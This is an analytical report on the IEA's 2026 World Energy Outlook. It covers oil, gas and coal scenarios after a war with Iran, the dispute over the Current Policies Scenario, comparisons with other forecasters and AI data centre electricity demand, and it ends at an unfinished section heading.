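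Under STEPS, new gas supply would create a surplus of 65 bcm in 2030, according to *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* by IISD, a Canadian think tank that supports a move away from fossil fuels. Exporters hope to sell the gas to Asia's growing economies. But many of these countries are moving directly from domestic coal to renewables, partly to avoid relying on a fuel whose price can triple in a year.

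The war may have removed the surplus. Qatar accounts for about 60 bcm a year of the planned expansion, and the two production lines that Iranian missiles disabled at Ras Laffan could make another 17 bcm. If Qatar opened none of its new capacity by 2030 and had not finished the repairs, supply would be about 77 bcm lower, which is more than the expected surplus. That assumption is pessimistic, since repairs should take three to five years. High prices are also giving buyers a reason to use less gas.

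Even in the CPS, which assumes that governments adopt no further policies, buyers would need until about 2035 to use up the LNG export capacity that companies had already planned. IISD puts LNG demand in that scenario at 880 bcm in 2035, slightly less than the 900 bcm a year that exporters were preparing to supply by 2030. Offshore Technology reports that LNG could eventually reach about 1,020 bcm.

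Gas plants can start quickly and run on windless evenings, so a country may keep them for decades while burning less gas in them each year. The number of gas plants is therefore a poor guide to gas demand. Electric vehicles can also shift demand from oil to gas, so not every barrel they displace is a net reduction in fossil fuel use. If gas plants with 50% efficiency supplied all 840 million electric vehicles in 2035, they would burn a little over 300 bcm a year, about 8% of present gas demand. The real figure will be much lower because renewables will generate much of the electricity.

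**Heating.** Most homes that use gas use it for heating, and heat pumps can supply the same heat with much less energy. The main limits on heat pumps are the cost of installation, the slow replacement of boilers and the extra demand on the grid on cold evenings. The growth in indoor temperature control is in cooling, and nearly all air conditioners run on electricity. In the 2026 Outlook, the energy needed to cool buildings overtakes the energy needed to heat them for the first time.

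In industry, heat pumps and electric boilers can make steam for food factories and paper mills, but kilns and furnaces that run at over 1,000°C are harder to convert. Fertiliser makers also use gas as a raw material, taking hydrogen from it to make ammonia. They could split water with electricity to get the hydrogen instead, but this usually costs more unless the electricity is very cheap.

The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters report on the 2026 Outlook, says that electrification already competes on cost across large parts of transport, heating and industry, but that inadequate grids, charging networks and power supplies could slow the change. Much of the outlook for gas therefore depends on how fast countries build power lines. In NZE, countries build no new gas-fired power stations, and IISD warns that many gas facilities would then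 have no use.

### Coal

The claim of a coming decline has the best support for coal, whose use peaks before 2030 in both CPS and STEPS. Yet between 2019 and 2024, coal demand grew 50% faster than demand for gas, the next fastest-growing fossil fuel. The IEA attributed this mainly to China.

In STEPS, coal use falls by more in China than it grows in India and Southeast Asia. China uses more than half of the world's coal and India about a seventh, so a 1% fall in China cancels nearly 4% growth in India. If China's coal use stayed level instead of falling, almost any growth in India and Southeast Asia would postpone the global peak.

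Power stations in emerging Asia burn roughly half of the world's coal, according to the Institute for Energy Research. How much they burn depends on how fast electricity demand rises, how fast renewables expand and whether gas is cheap enough to compete. The war has made gas much less competitive. In countries with their own coal mines, renewables are now coal's main competitor.

One can estimate how much room the expansion of clean power leaves for coal. Under STEPS, Evans reported in 2025, solar output rises by 344% by 2035, wind by 178% and nuclear by 39%. Starting from round figures of 2,100, 2,500 and 2,800 TWh in 2024, that adds:

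- **Solar:** about 7,200 TWh
- **Wind:** about 4,450 TWh
- **Nuclear:** about 1,100 TWh

The total is roughly 12,750 TWh. If electricity generation rises by 40%, in line with demand, the world will need about 12,400 TWh more. Clean sources can meet all of that with a small surplus, which new hydropower would increase. Fossil-fuelled generation would then fall slightly, and coal-fired generation would fall further if gas plants supplied a larger share of the remainder.

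If generation rose by 45% instead of 40%, the world would need another 1,550 TWh, and fossil-fuelled plants would probably have to supply some of it. Faster electrification can therefore delay the decline of coal unless countries also build clean power faster. China has the most influence here too, because it accounts for 45–60% of new renewable capacity over the next decade across the scenarios, according to New Energy World.

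Steel depends on coal because blast furnaces use coke, a fuel made from coal, to remove the oxygen from iron ore as well as to provide heat. Each tonne of steel made this way takes roughly three-quarters of a tonne of coal. Electric arc furnaces can melt scrap without coke, but the world does not have enough scrap to meet demand for steel. Steelmakers can also remove the oxygen with hydrogen, although few do so yet because of the cost.

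The supply of scrap grows as old buildings, cars and machines reach the end of their lives. China should have more of it over time because it built so much in the past 30 years. India still has relatively little, and a blast furnace that opens there now can run for decades. Coal use in steel is therefore likely to fall later than coal use in power stations, where a solar farm can start to replace coal as soon as it is connected to the grid.

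### The fall in oil use in 2026

Oil use has begun to fall only in the sense that it will be lower in 2026 than in 2025. The IEA repeatedly lowered its forecast as the crisis went on. The May and July figures are calculated from the size of the following month's revision.

| IEA monthly report, 2026 | Expected change in oil demand in 2026, million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| May | −0.4 |
| June | −1.1 |
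| July | −1.1 |
| August | −1.6 |
| September | −2.5 |

When the June report came out, traders expected the Strait of Hormuz to reopen soon, as the headline of World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026) shows. By September, talks between the United States and Iran had stalled, and the IEA no longer expected normal oil flows before 2027, according to Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 global oil demand forecast* (2026). The agency lowered its forecast again in October, citing rising fuel prices, limited supplies and a worsening economy, according to ABC News' *Energy agency lowers world oil demand forecast for the year* (2026).

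The timing suggests that a shortage caused the fall in demand. In August the IEA estimated that demand was 4.9 million barrels a day lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, and it forecast a year-on-year fall of 2.8 million in the third quarter and a rise of 0.58 million in the fourth, according to Gulf News' *Global oil demand expected to decline by 1.6 mb/d in 2026*. For the decline to average 1.6 million over the whole year, demand must have grown by about 0.7 million barrels a day in the first quarter. The war began two-thirds of the way through that quarter, so oil use was still rising at about its 2025 pace until shipping through the strait nearly stopped.

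Electric cars can explain only a small part of the fall. If people buy 24 million of them in 2026, those cars will displace about 0.29 million barrels a day, less than an eighth of the 2.5 million fall. The earlier trend was upward despite an effect of nearly that size.

Stored oil kept consumption from falling further. Stocks in storage and on tankers fell by 507 million barrels between the end of February and the end of August, an average of 2.8 million a day. The IEA warned that these reserves were shrinking and that the world's refineries were working at their limit. By the time the Outlook was published in November, the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply, equal to four weeks of world use, and 60 bcm of gas.

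The IEA expected much of the oil demand lost in 2026 to return. In August it forecast that demand would grow by 2.4 million barrels a day in 2027, as supply recovered by 8.3 million. That would have taken demand to a record, 0.8 million barrels a day above its 2025 level. In September the IEA forecast a larger fall for 2026. With the same rebound, demand in 2027 would be about 0.1 million barrels a day below its 2025 level, so nearly all of the fall would still be reversed.

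A later reopening would delay this recovery, and some demand may never return. In June the IEA found that deep cuts in demand had spread beyond the industries and regions that the war hit first, according to Argus Media's *IEA cuts 2026 demand forecast, sees huge 2027 surplus* (2026). A family that cancels a holiday can fly the next year, but demand from a factory that closes for good is lost unless a factory elsewhere takes over its orders. The most lasting reductions come from replacing equipment, because someone who bought an electric car when petrol was expensive will usually keep driving it after the price falls.

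The surplus in the Argus headline could discourage such purchases. If Gulf producers return to a market in which other countries have raised their output, oil prices may fall sharply. Countries will buy some of the extra oil to refill their reserves, and replacing 507 million barrels within a year would take about 1.4 million barrels a day. Once the reserves are refilled, cheap petrol would reduce the money drivers save by switching to an electric car, just as they were starting to forget the shortage.

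### A stronger response to the crisis

The IEA added an Additional Response Case to the 2026 Outlook to study lasting effects. It assumes that concern about energy security leads governments and markets to electrify faster, use energy more efficiently and rely less on imported fossil fuels. These changes go beyond the policies in STEPS, but the IEA does not work back from a climate target as it does in NZE.

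In this case, the world uses 97 million barrels of oil a day in 2035, about 4% less than in 2025 and 4.4 million barrels (also about 4%) less than in STEPS. By 2050, use falls to 85 million barrels a day, 16% below 2025. The decline averages 0.9% a year between 2035 and 2050, which would still leave the world far from the end of oil use.

Electric vehicles displace more than 11 million barrels of oil a day in the new case, compared with 10 million in the 2025 version of STEPS. If the 2025 figure still holds, additional electric vehicles account for about a quarter of the reduction of 4.4 million barrels a day. The remaining 3 million or more would have to come from other changes, such as more efficient engines, or homes and factories that stop burning oil. Achieving the whole reduction with electric vehicles alone would take about 370 million more of them than the 840 million in STEPS.

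Gas demand in this case is more than 300 bcm lower than in STEPS. Assuming this comparison is also for 2035, the reduction offsets most of the nearly 400 bcm of growth in STEPS over the decade, so gas use would be only slightly higher than in 2025. The reduction is also about as large as all the LNG export capacity that companies planned to add by 2030. Not all of it would be in LNG, but reducing reliance on imports would affect LNG more than domestic gas. Companies building export terminals therefore have more to lose from this case than most oil producers.

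Evans mentions a steeper decline for oil and gas but not for coal. Concern about imports discourages coal use much less, because China and India, the two largest users, mine most of their own.

Like the main scenarios, the case is not a forecast. A longer crisis would make the strong response more likely, and a quick return of cheap oil and gas would make it less likely.

Before the crisis, the world needed about 20 million barrels of oil a day to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. In one of the Outlook's cases, in which significant risks to shipping persist, that need could fall to 8.5 million in 2030 and to less than 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). This case is not CPS, STEPS or NZE. It may be a version of the Additional Response Case, but Beer's count of five futures suggests that it is separate,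 since the three main scenarios and the Additional Response Case make only four.

Lower oil demand can explain only a small part of this drop. The need for shipments through the strait falls by more than 18 million barrels a day, while world oil demand in the Additional Response Case is only about 4 million lower in 2035 than in 2025. Even if that whole decline came from Gulf exports, more than 14 million barrels a day would have to reach buyers by another route or come from other countries. Saudi Arabia can already pump crude to the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates has a pipeline to a port outside the strait. The IEA expects the Middle East to remain the world's largest oil exporter even in this case, so new pipelines and ports must carry much of the oil that would otherwise pass through the strait.

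### Renewables, emissions and warming

Renewables will become the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s, ahead of oil, coal and gas individually. Evans (2026) pointed out on Bluesky that this is true "even in primary energy", the measure that makes renewables' contribution look smallest. The three fossil fuels combined could still supply more energy than renewables for years after that date.

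In STEPS, renewables as a group meet all the growth in world energy demand from the 2030s. This earlier turning point matters more for the question of decline because total fossil fuel use can then no longer grow, although gas may still rise a little while coal falls. The headline of Evans's 2025 analysis put the peak for all fossil fuels before 2030, provided governments did not abandon their stated policies. The decline is therefore still a few years away in STEPS, although the Guardian interview seemed to place it in the past.

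Carbon dioxide emissions can peak before fossil fuel use does because some fuels emit more than others. Coal releases about 70% more carbon dioxide than gas per unit of energy, so replacing coal with the same amount of energy from gas lowers emissions. Evans reports from the 2026 Outlook that global carbon dioxide emissions from energy might have peaked in 2025, at a little over 38 billion tonnes.

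Whether 2025 remains the peak year for carbon dioxide emissions depends largely on how soon coal-fired generation starts to fall again. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so using 2.5 million fewer barrels a day cuts annual emissions by about 390 million tonnes, or 1% of the total. The IEA also expected emissions from power stations to rise by 1% in 2026, which adds back about 0.4% of the total. Overall, emissions would fall by around 0.6% in 2026. But if oil demand then recovers by 2.4 million barrels a day, emissions will be slightly higher in 2027 than in 2025, unless those from power stations or industry fall in the meantime.

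A peak in emissions would not stop warming, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. By a common central estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. If energy emissions stayed at 38 billion tonnes a year, they would add about 0.17°C per decade. Temperatures stop rising only when net emissions are close to zero, and neither CPS nor STEPS comes near that by 2050.

Evans puts warming this century at 2.4°C or more. Headwaters Wire, summarising the IEA's press release, gives 2.5°C to 2.9°C for current and stated policies, the same range as in the 2025 edition. The two accounts are compatible if the 2.4°C figure is for the Additional Response Case, which seems likely because that case cuts oil and gas use below STEPS without coming close to net zero. If so, even a strong reaction to the largest energy shock in history would lower warming by only about 0.1°C.

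In NZE, warming is still 1.5°C in 2100, but the scenario no longer keeps it below that level until then. Warming reaches about 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades. To bring it back down, people would have to cut their use of coal, oil and gas far faster than in any of the Outlook's other scenarios, and then remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they release.

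## Why forecasts of fossil fuel demand disagree

In 2025, OPEC expected the world to use 123 million barrels of oil a day by mid-century. Demand reaches 113 million in the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025), and around 97 million in its Stated Policies Scenario, according to BOFIT (2025), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is about a quarter of present demand. Most of it comes from different assumptions about what governments will do and how soon people will replace their cars and equipment, but some comes from different ways of counting oil.

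### What a scenario can tell us

Newspapers often use "scenario", "forecast" and "prediction" interchangeably, but Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* distinguishes them. A scenario works out what would happen if a set of assumptions held. A forecast is a best estimate based on current evidence, and a prediction asserts that something will happen. The IEA's monthly oil reports contain forecasts, while its long-run Outlook contains only scenarios. Yet many headlines about the 2025 edition said that oil and gas use would rise until 2050, which was true only in the Current Policies Scenario.

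The IEA assumes the same population and economic growth in every scenario (*Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025*, 2025), so neither can explain why oil demand peaks in the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) but not in the Current Policies Scenario (CPS). The modellers vary how they interpret government policy and how quickly new technologies spread.

How a scenario interprets a policy matters most when the policy has an end date. Japan's standards require new cars to use about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km in 2030, and both scenarios assume that carmakers comply. In CPS, new cars still use 4 litres after 2030, while in STEPS they improve to about 3 litres by 2050. Someone who drives a new car 10,000 km in 2050 would therefore use about 400 litres in CPS and 300 in STEPS, although Japan has the same law in both.

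Governments also reverse their policies. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (Raimi, Joiner and colleagues, 2026) compares the IEA's projections of US coal power in Outlooks published between 2015 and 2025. The projections for 2035 range from 29 TWh to 1,740 TWh. They come from different scenarios, and technology and fuel prices also changed over the decade, but federal policy was a major cause of the wide range.

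Organisations assume different rates of economic growth. If one forecaster expects a richer world and so has oil demand growing 0.3 percentage points a year faster than another, its forecast for 2050 is about 8 million barrels a day higher. These differences can be largest for India and Africa, because incomes and car ownership there are still low.

Prices can raise or lower demand for fossil fuels. The cost of solar panels and batteries has fallen by about 90% since 2010, and the IEA expects clean technologies to become another 10–40% cheaper by 2035. Cheap batteries help electric cars compete with petrol cars, while cheap oil makes it harder for them. Yet in the Current Policies Scenario (CPS), oil and gas prices rise until 2050, according to the IEA's *Expanding the world we know*, and electric car sales still stall in most countries. A lack of places to charge could cause this, but charging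 seems unlikely to remain so poor for 25 years.

### How electric car sales move the oil peak

In the CPS, electric cars reach nearly 100% of car sales in China and the European Union by 2035 but stay near their current share almost everywhere else. Their global share therefore peaks at about 40%, compared with more than half in STEPS. It later falls slightly because a growing proportion of car buyers live in countries where the electric share has stalled.

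The effect of this one assumption on oil can be estimated in three steps:

1. In a market of 80 million cars, a share 10 percentage points lower means that people buy 8 million more petrol and diesel cars a year.
2. At the average saving of 4.3 barrels a year per electric vehicle, those 8 million cars add about 0.09 million barrels a day to oil demand, and each later year of such sales adds the same again.
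3. In STEPS, oil demand falls from 102 million barrels a day around 2030 to 97 million in 2050, an average of 0.25 million a year.

Replacing electric cars' share of sales in STEPS with the CPS share, which is 10 points lower, would cancel a little over a third of the decline in oil demand. Demand would still peak around 2030 but fall more slowly afterwards. To cancel the whole decline, the share would have to be about 26 points lower, roughly where it was in 2025. These estimates assume that each car is driven 10,000 km a year. At 15,000 km, the 10-point difference would cancel more than half of the decline. The gap between the two scenarios probably widens after 2035, which would make the effect larger in the 2040s.

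The IEA ran a similar test in its 2024 Outlook, combining slower electric car sales with other changes that would raise fossil fuel use. Oil demand still peaked by 2035, Carbon Brief reported. Slow electric car sales can therefore delay the peak, but removing it takes other pessimistic assumptions.

One reason the forecasts disagree is that the fuel efficiency of petrol cars improves much more slowly in CPS. Road transport uses about 45 million barrels of oil a day. If the world's vehicles burned 5% more fuel per kilometre, they would use another 2.25 million barrels a day, more than half of the difference between the two scenarios in 2035. It would take about 190 million electric cars to save that much. Fuel standards affect every new car with an engine, though they get far less attention than electric cars.

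### The IEA's record on peaks

In 2023, the IEA found that coal, oil and gas would each peak before 2030 if governments carried out their stated policies. It had reached that position in stages and has since retreated from part of it, as Evans showed in 2025:

| Edition | Coal | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Structural decline | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| 2022 | Peak within a few years | Peak in the mid-2030s | Peak by the end of the decade |
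| 2023 | Peak before 2030 | Peak before 2030 | Peak before 2030 |
| 2024 | Decline from around 2025 | Peak towards 2030 | Peak towards 2030 |
| 2025 | At or very near its peak | Peak around 2030 | Growth until 2035 |

The 2023 finding has held up worst for gas, because the IEA has since moved the peak back by at least five years. The IEA has barely changed the date for oil, but in its 2025 edition it projected about 5% more oil demand in 2050 than in the previous one. Oil use fell in 2026 because of a shortage, so the fall doesn't confirm the IEA's reasoning about electric cars.

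Coal use was expected to start declining around 2025, but it grew by 0.4% that year to a record. The error was small but part of a pattern. The IEA had already described coal as being in structural decline in 2020, but demand rose by 3.2% a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Raimi and colleagues. Coal use could still peak before 2030, as the IEA said in 2023.

The coal forecasts went wrong partly because the IEA underestimated electricity demand. In its 2024 Outlook, it raised its forecast of demand in 2030 by 1,700 TWh, nearly as much electricity as India uses. It raised its forecast of solar output by only 1,000 TWh, so it also raised its forecast of coal power, by almost 900 TWh. The extra demand came mainly from light industry, especially in China, where many of the factories made clean technology. Making solar panels and batteries therefore added to coal use, even though the equipment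 would later replace coal.

### The years of underestimated solar growth

The IEA's largest and most consistent error was underestimating the growth of solar power. In the main scenario of its 2015 Outlook, solar capacity reached 1,405 GW in 2050. The world had already passed that by 2023, with 1,610 GW. By 2024 the IEA expected more than 16,000 GW in 2050.

The IEA underestimated solar power even in scenarios that assumed strong climate policy. In its 2012 scenario for keeping warming below 2°C, solar panels generated 2,200 TWh in 2035, but actual generation had already reached nearly 2,700 TWh in 2025.

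An IEA scenario isn't a forecast, so a single edition can't be wrong in the same way. But when growth exceeds the main scenario for well over a decade, the scenario's assumptions are probably too cautious, and readers can reasonably allow for that. One likely cause is that the scenario held policy nearly constant while governments kept adding support. Costs also fell faster than modellers expected.

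The error in the IEA's solar forecasts has become smaller. The 2024 Outlook was slightly too optimistic in forecasting that solar would overtake nuclear, wind and hydropower in 2026. By mid-2026, the IEA expected solar to pass wind but remain behind hydropower.

The IEA's Current Policies Scenario (CPS) repeats the old pattern of holding solar additions flat, at 540 GW a year until 2035. Sustainability by Numbers considers this too pessimistic but more defensible than the scenario's assumption about electric cars, because China installs so much of the world's solar capacity that other countries would struggle to offset a slowdown there. The IEA's forecast for 2026–2031 implies solar additions of about 600 GW a year, only 11% more than in the CPS.

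### The dispute over the Current Policies Scenario

In 2020 the IEA dropped its Current Policies Scenario, the only one in which governments adopted no new policies, saying it was "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing in the circumstances of the time. After the agency said in 2023 that demand for all three fossil fuels would soon peak, Republicans in the US Senate objected, and some in the party argued that such findings discouraged investment in oil and gas.

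Pressure on the IEA grew when Donald Trump returned to office. In July 2025, The Irish Times reported, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the agency's modelling of peak fossil fuels "total nonsense" and said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw its support. The United States pays 14% of the IEA's budget. Four months later, the IEA brought back its Current Policies Scenario (CPS) and placed it before the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) in both the main text and the data tables.

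The IEA denied that it had given in to American pressure. It said the outlook had become more uncertain and that all its member governments had expressed interest in multiple scenarios. In a commentary before publication, it also said that it had dropped CPS because of the turmoil of the pandemic and could now usefully return to it. In 2020, however, it had treated the scenario as implausible. The timing suggests that pressure played a part, although the IEA could also have had good technical reasons for bringing CPS back.

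Supporters of fossil fuels welcomed the change. OPEC called it a "rendezvous with reality", according to Vietnam Star. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, a critique from the American think tank NCEA, argued that earlier editions had no scenario for the path the world was actually on. They all assumed that governments would meet various transition goals, an assumption NCEA considered unrealistic.

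Climate groups objected to both the decision and the scenario. In the press release *International Energy Agency reanimates fossil fuels growth scenario* (2025), Follow This, an organisation of climate-minded shareholders, accused the IEA of giving in to the United States. ACCR (2025), an Australian shareholder group, told investors it was implausible for governments to abandon even the policies they had already committed to.

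The IEA's Current Policies Scenario (CPS) assumes that many governments do not follow through on their plans. In this scenario, Japan and South Korea do not carry out their latest electricity plans, EU countries miss their dates for closing coal plants, and India, Brazil and Turkey never start their planned carbon markets. The IEA rejects the label "business as usual" for the scenario because solar panels and electric cars are already spreading quickly.

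The car market in 2026 gives some early evidence. In CPS, electric cars' share of sales rises by an average of 1.5 points a year, but in 2026 the share was on course to rise by about 4 points. Part of that increase came from high petrol prices and weak sales of other cars, so it may not last. But electric car sales set records in nearly 100 countries in 2025, before the war, according to the IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year are set to be* (2026). That is difficult to reconcile with the stall CPS projects outside China and Europe. Sales dropped in the United States, which fits CPS much better.

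A scenario based only on existing policies becomes outdated when new laws change energy policy. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility calculated that fossil fuels supply 11% less energy up to 2040 in the 2025 version of the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, its least ambitious, than in the 2015 version.

The dispute matters to oil companies because they decide on new fields years before they sell the oil. Laura Cozzi of the IEA wrote in the Italian journal RiEnergia that CPS requires new projects to supply about 25 million barrels a day by 2035. Demand rises by 5 million, so the other 20 million must replace falling output from existing fields. If those fields declined at the same rate in STEPS, companies would still need new projects to supply about 21 million barrels a day. A peak around 2030 would therefore reduce the need for new projects by about a sixth. The peak would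 affect companies much more after 2035, when some of the new fields would still be producing for a shrinking market.

### OPEC, oil companies and independent forecasters

OPEC's figure of 123 million barrels a day comes from a reference scenario that assumes little new policy, so comparing it with the IEA's 97 million is misleading. The IEA's Current Policies Scenario (CPS), at 113 million, is the closer match. The starting points also differ. OPEC counts biofuels and puts 2024 demand at almost 104 million barrels a day, while the IEA puts it at 100 million. OPEC therefore expects growth of about 18%, compared with 13% in the CPS. Nearly 4 million of the 10 million barrels a day separating the two forecasts was already present in the 2024 figures.

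Forecasters also differ in what they count. Most count fuel for international shipping and flights as demand in the region where the ships and aircraft refuel, but the IEA and the Institute of Energy Economics, Japan (IEEJ) do not. ExxonMobil includes gas that producers burn off at the well. The IEA counts electricity that wind and solar farms could have generated when grid operators made them cut output, but other forecasters leave it out.

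Raimi and colleagues at Resources for the Future, a non-profit research institute in Washington, converted 15 scenarios from eight organisations to a common basis as far as they could, and grouped them by how much policy change each assumes. The next table draws mainly on their comparison. Its percentages are changes from 2024 to 2050, and all the outlooks date from 2025.

| Outlook | Oil in 2050 | Gas in 2050 | Coal in 2050 |
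|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC, reference | 123 million barrels a day | Higher | At least a fifth lower |
| ExxonMobil, reference | Modestly higher | Higher, with 56% more gas power | At least a fifth lower |
| IEEJ, reference | Modestly higher | Higher, with 56% more gas power | At least a fifth lower, but 77% higher in India |
| IEA, CPS | 113 million barrels a day | 31% higher | About a fifth lower |
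| IEA, STEPS | 97 million barrels a day | Nearly 10% higher | Lower than in CPS |
| BloombergNEF, energy transition | Lower | Higher, at 28% of all energy | Lower |

Forecasters agree on the direction of coal demand and disagree mainly about oil. Much of their disagreement about oil is over demand in Asia and Africa. Chinese oil demand falls by 2050 in every scenario except OPEC's and one from the Norwegian oil company Equinor. Indian oil demand more than doubles in the reference scenarios but rises by 40–70% in those that allow for policy changes.

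All these organisations have interests. OPEC's members depend on selling oil, and a forecast of steady growth helps them argue for investment and against climate policies. ExxonMobil sells oil and gas. BloombergNEF sells research to investors and companies, many of them in clean energy. IEEJ is based in Japan, which imports almost all its fuel and worries about running short. The IEA advises the governments of mostly fuel-importing countries, and its largest funder wants to export more oil and gas.

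The forecasts match these interests only roughly. OPEC forecasts the highest oil demand and the slowest growth in renewables, as one would expect. But carbon dioxide emissions fall by 29% by 2050 in ExxonMobil's reference scenario, which is more than in the IEA's STEPS, where they fall by slightly more than a fifth, from a little over 38 billion tonnes to just under 30 billion. (Raimi and colleagues give only 6% for STEPS, which doesn't fit the IEA's own figures.) And IEEJ, rather than OPEC, expects the largest increase in Indian coal use.

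Raimi and colleagues suspect that the forecasters share some errors. Wind and solar output grew by more than 18% a year between 2014 and 2024, but it grows by only 9% a year to 2050 in even the most optimistic scenario they examined. The forecasts may be too low, even though growth usually slows as an industry gets larger. They also doubt that coal power will fall as quickly as expected, because China and India are opening coal plants faster than they close them, though those plants may run for fewer hours, as they did in 2025. If both suspicions are right, the world will use more electricity than the forecasters expect, and fossil fuel demand could end up close to their projections despite the errors.

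None of the 2025 outlooks allowed for the war with Iran. By August 2026, the IEA expected world oil supply in 2026 to be 4.3 million barrels a day lower than in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast amid Hormuz disruption* (2026). This drop is about as large as the difference between CPS and STEPS oil demand in 2035. Raimi and colleagues point out that high prices in the 1970s led to a wave of investment in efficiency and alternative fuels, and think the present disruption could do the same if it lasts.

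## How much electricity AI data centres need

Data centres are likely to add less to the world's electricity demand over the decade to 2035 than electric transport or air conditioning, the other two causes of growth that Birol named to The Guardian. All data centres together used about 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7% of the world's electricity. The IEA special report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) projects that they will use 945 TWh in 2030, which would be about 2.8%.

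Much of this electricity has little to do with AI, since data centres also store files, host websites and run companies' software. AI-focused data centres contain many servers with accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do large numbers of calculations at once. Their electricity use grew by 50% in 2025 and should more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. That implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the data centre total. These figures cover everything that runs in AI-focused data centres, so they include some work unrelated to AI and leave out AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

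### What the IEA revised

The IEA's central projection for data centre electricity demand in 2030 has not changed. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) already gave 945 TWh, slightly more than Japan's total consumption. The 950 TWh in some of the IEA's 2026 material is the same number rounded. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), published on the day of the 2026 Outlook, still said in its headline that demand could double by 2030.

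Spencer and Singh present four cases:

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster and shortages ease | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and shortages | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same use of AI as in Base, with less energy per task | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local delays | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

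The IEA lowered its 2030 figure for Lift-Off, its highest case, by about a fifth. In the 2025 version, consumption tripled between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) attributes the nearly unchanged central outlook to bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology.

Without those bottlenecks, the investment figures would point to a higher projection. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres, and planned to spend about 75% more in 2026, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. But accelerators need specialised fast memory, and manufacturers take about two years to get a new chip factory running. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Some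 of the extra spending has therefore probably gone to higher prices instead of more computing.

### From servers to terawatt-hours

Few operators publish their electricity use, so the IEA estimates it from the equipment they install. Its method, which the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed over two decades, has four steps:

1. Estimate how many servers are running from the number that manufacturers ship each year and how long they last.
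2. Estimate each server's average power. This is its idle power plus the difference between maximum and idle power, multiplied by the share of its computing capacity in use.
3. Multiply by the hours in a year, and add the electricity that storage and network equipment uses.
4. Multiply by the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of its total electricity use to that of the computing equipment alone. The difference is mostly cooling and losses in power conversion.

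One rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips holds 72 GPUs of 1 kW each, but its power density is 130 kW because processors, storage and networking also need power. If the rack draws 39 kW when idle and customers use 60% of its capacity, its average power is 39 + 0.6 × 91, or about 94 kW, and it uses 820 MWh a year. A typical hyperscale data centre, run by one of the largest cloud companies, has a PUE of 1.13, which raises the total to about 930 MWh. A typical colocation centre, where companies rent space for their servers, has a PUE of 1.49, which raises it to about 1,220 MWh.

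If customers used 80% of its capacity instead of 60%, the rack would do a third more work but use only 19% more electricity, because its idle power stays the same. Data centres that keep their servers busy therefore use less electricity per task.

The world total follows the same logic. In 2025, computing equipment with a capacity of 82 GW ran at an average of 49% of that capacity, and the average PUE was 1.38:

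82 GW × 8.76 × 0.49 × 1.38 = about 485 TWh

In the Base Case, computing capacity reaches 174 GW by 2030 and average PUE falls to 1.29. If PUE had stayed at 1.38, consumption would be about 65 TWh higher. Better cooling and power supplies therefore offset only a small part of the effect of doubling the number of machines.

Some of the inputs are weak. The IEA applies American estimates of servers' power, lifetime and utilisation to the whole world, although more than half of the consumption is outside the United States. It divides the total among countries partly by using a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption. Company reports provide only a limited check. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the IEA's world total, and the IEA had to infer Amazon's consumption from its water use.

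### Efficiency, agents and the amount people use AI

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported that the energy used per text prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025, when its median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). Spencer and Singh calculate that 10 billion prompts a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use less than 4 TWh a year even at 1 Wh each. That is less than 1% of the electricity data centres use, so text chat cannot justify their planned expansion.

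AI agents could raise electricity demand much more. An agent plans a task, calls on other software and checks its own results, often running a model many times. Spencer and Singh estimate that GPUs use 0.05 Wh for a simple text answer from a medium-sized model and about 50 Wh, a thousand times as much, for an agent that uses extended reasoning. Ten billion such agent tasks a day would use more than 180 TWh a year, over a third of all data centre electricity in 2025. If the energy per task fell tenfold, the same number of tasks would use about 18 TWh.

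A forecast based on AI tasks would therefore vary widely with its assumptions about agents and efficiency. Counting servers is a better basis because server production capacity changes more slowly. Efficiency gains lower the IEA's estimate only if companies buy fewer servers, run them less or choose ones that draw less power. When chips are scarce, companies are more likely to use the capacity freed by efficiency gains for additional or harder tasks.

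Growth in AI use has recently outweighed savings in electricity per user. The main AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, while electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by half. On those figures, electricity per user fell by about 50%, although the periods may not match exactly and the total includes training new models. In the High Efficiency Case, where AI use grows as in the Base Case, smaller models and other improvements save only 77 TWh in 2030, or 8%.

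### Investment and the years after 2030

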